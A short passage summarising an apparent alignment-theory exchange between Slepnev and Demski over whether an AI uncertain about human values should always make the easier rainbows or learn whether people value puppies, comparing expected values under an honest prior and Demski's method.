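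Slepnev objected to the treatment of the main example. If which universe is real makes no difference under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should always make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even split described what people prefer. But if it describes their uncertainty about what they truly value, always making rainbows may give them nothing of value, when the AI could easily have learned what they wanted. Slepnev answered that the assumption of nosy neighbours removes this difference. He is correct under the honest prior, where always making rainbows is worth 100 on average and making what people value is worth 95. Under Demski's method the average is 5 points lower, but people who turn out to value puppies get 90 instead of nothing.
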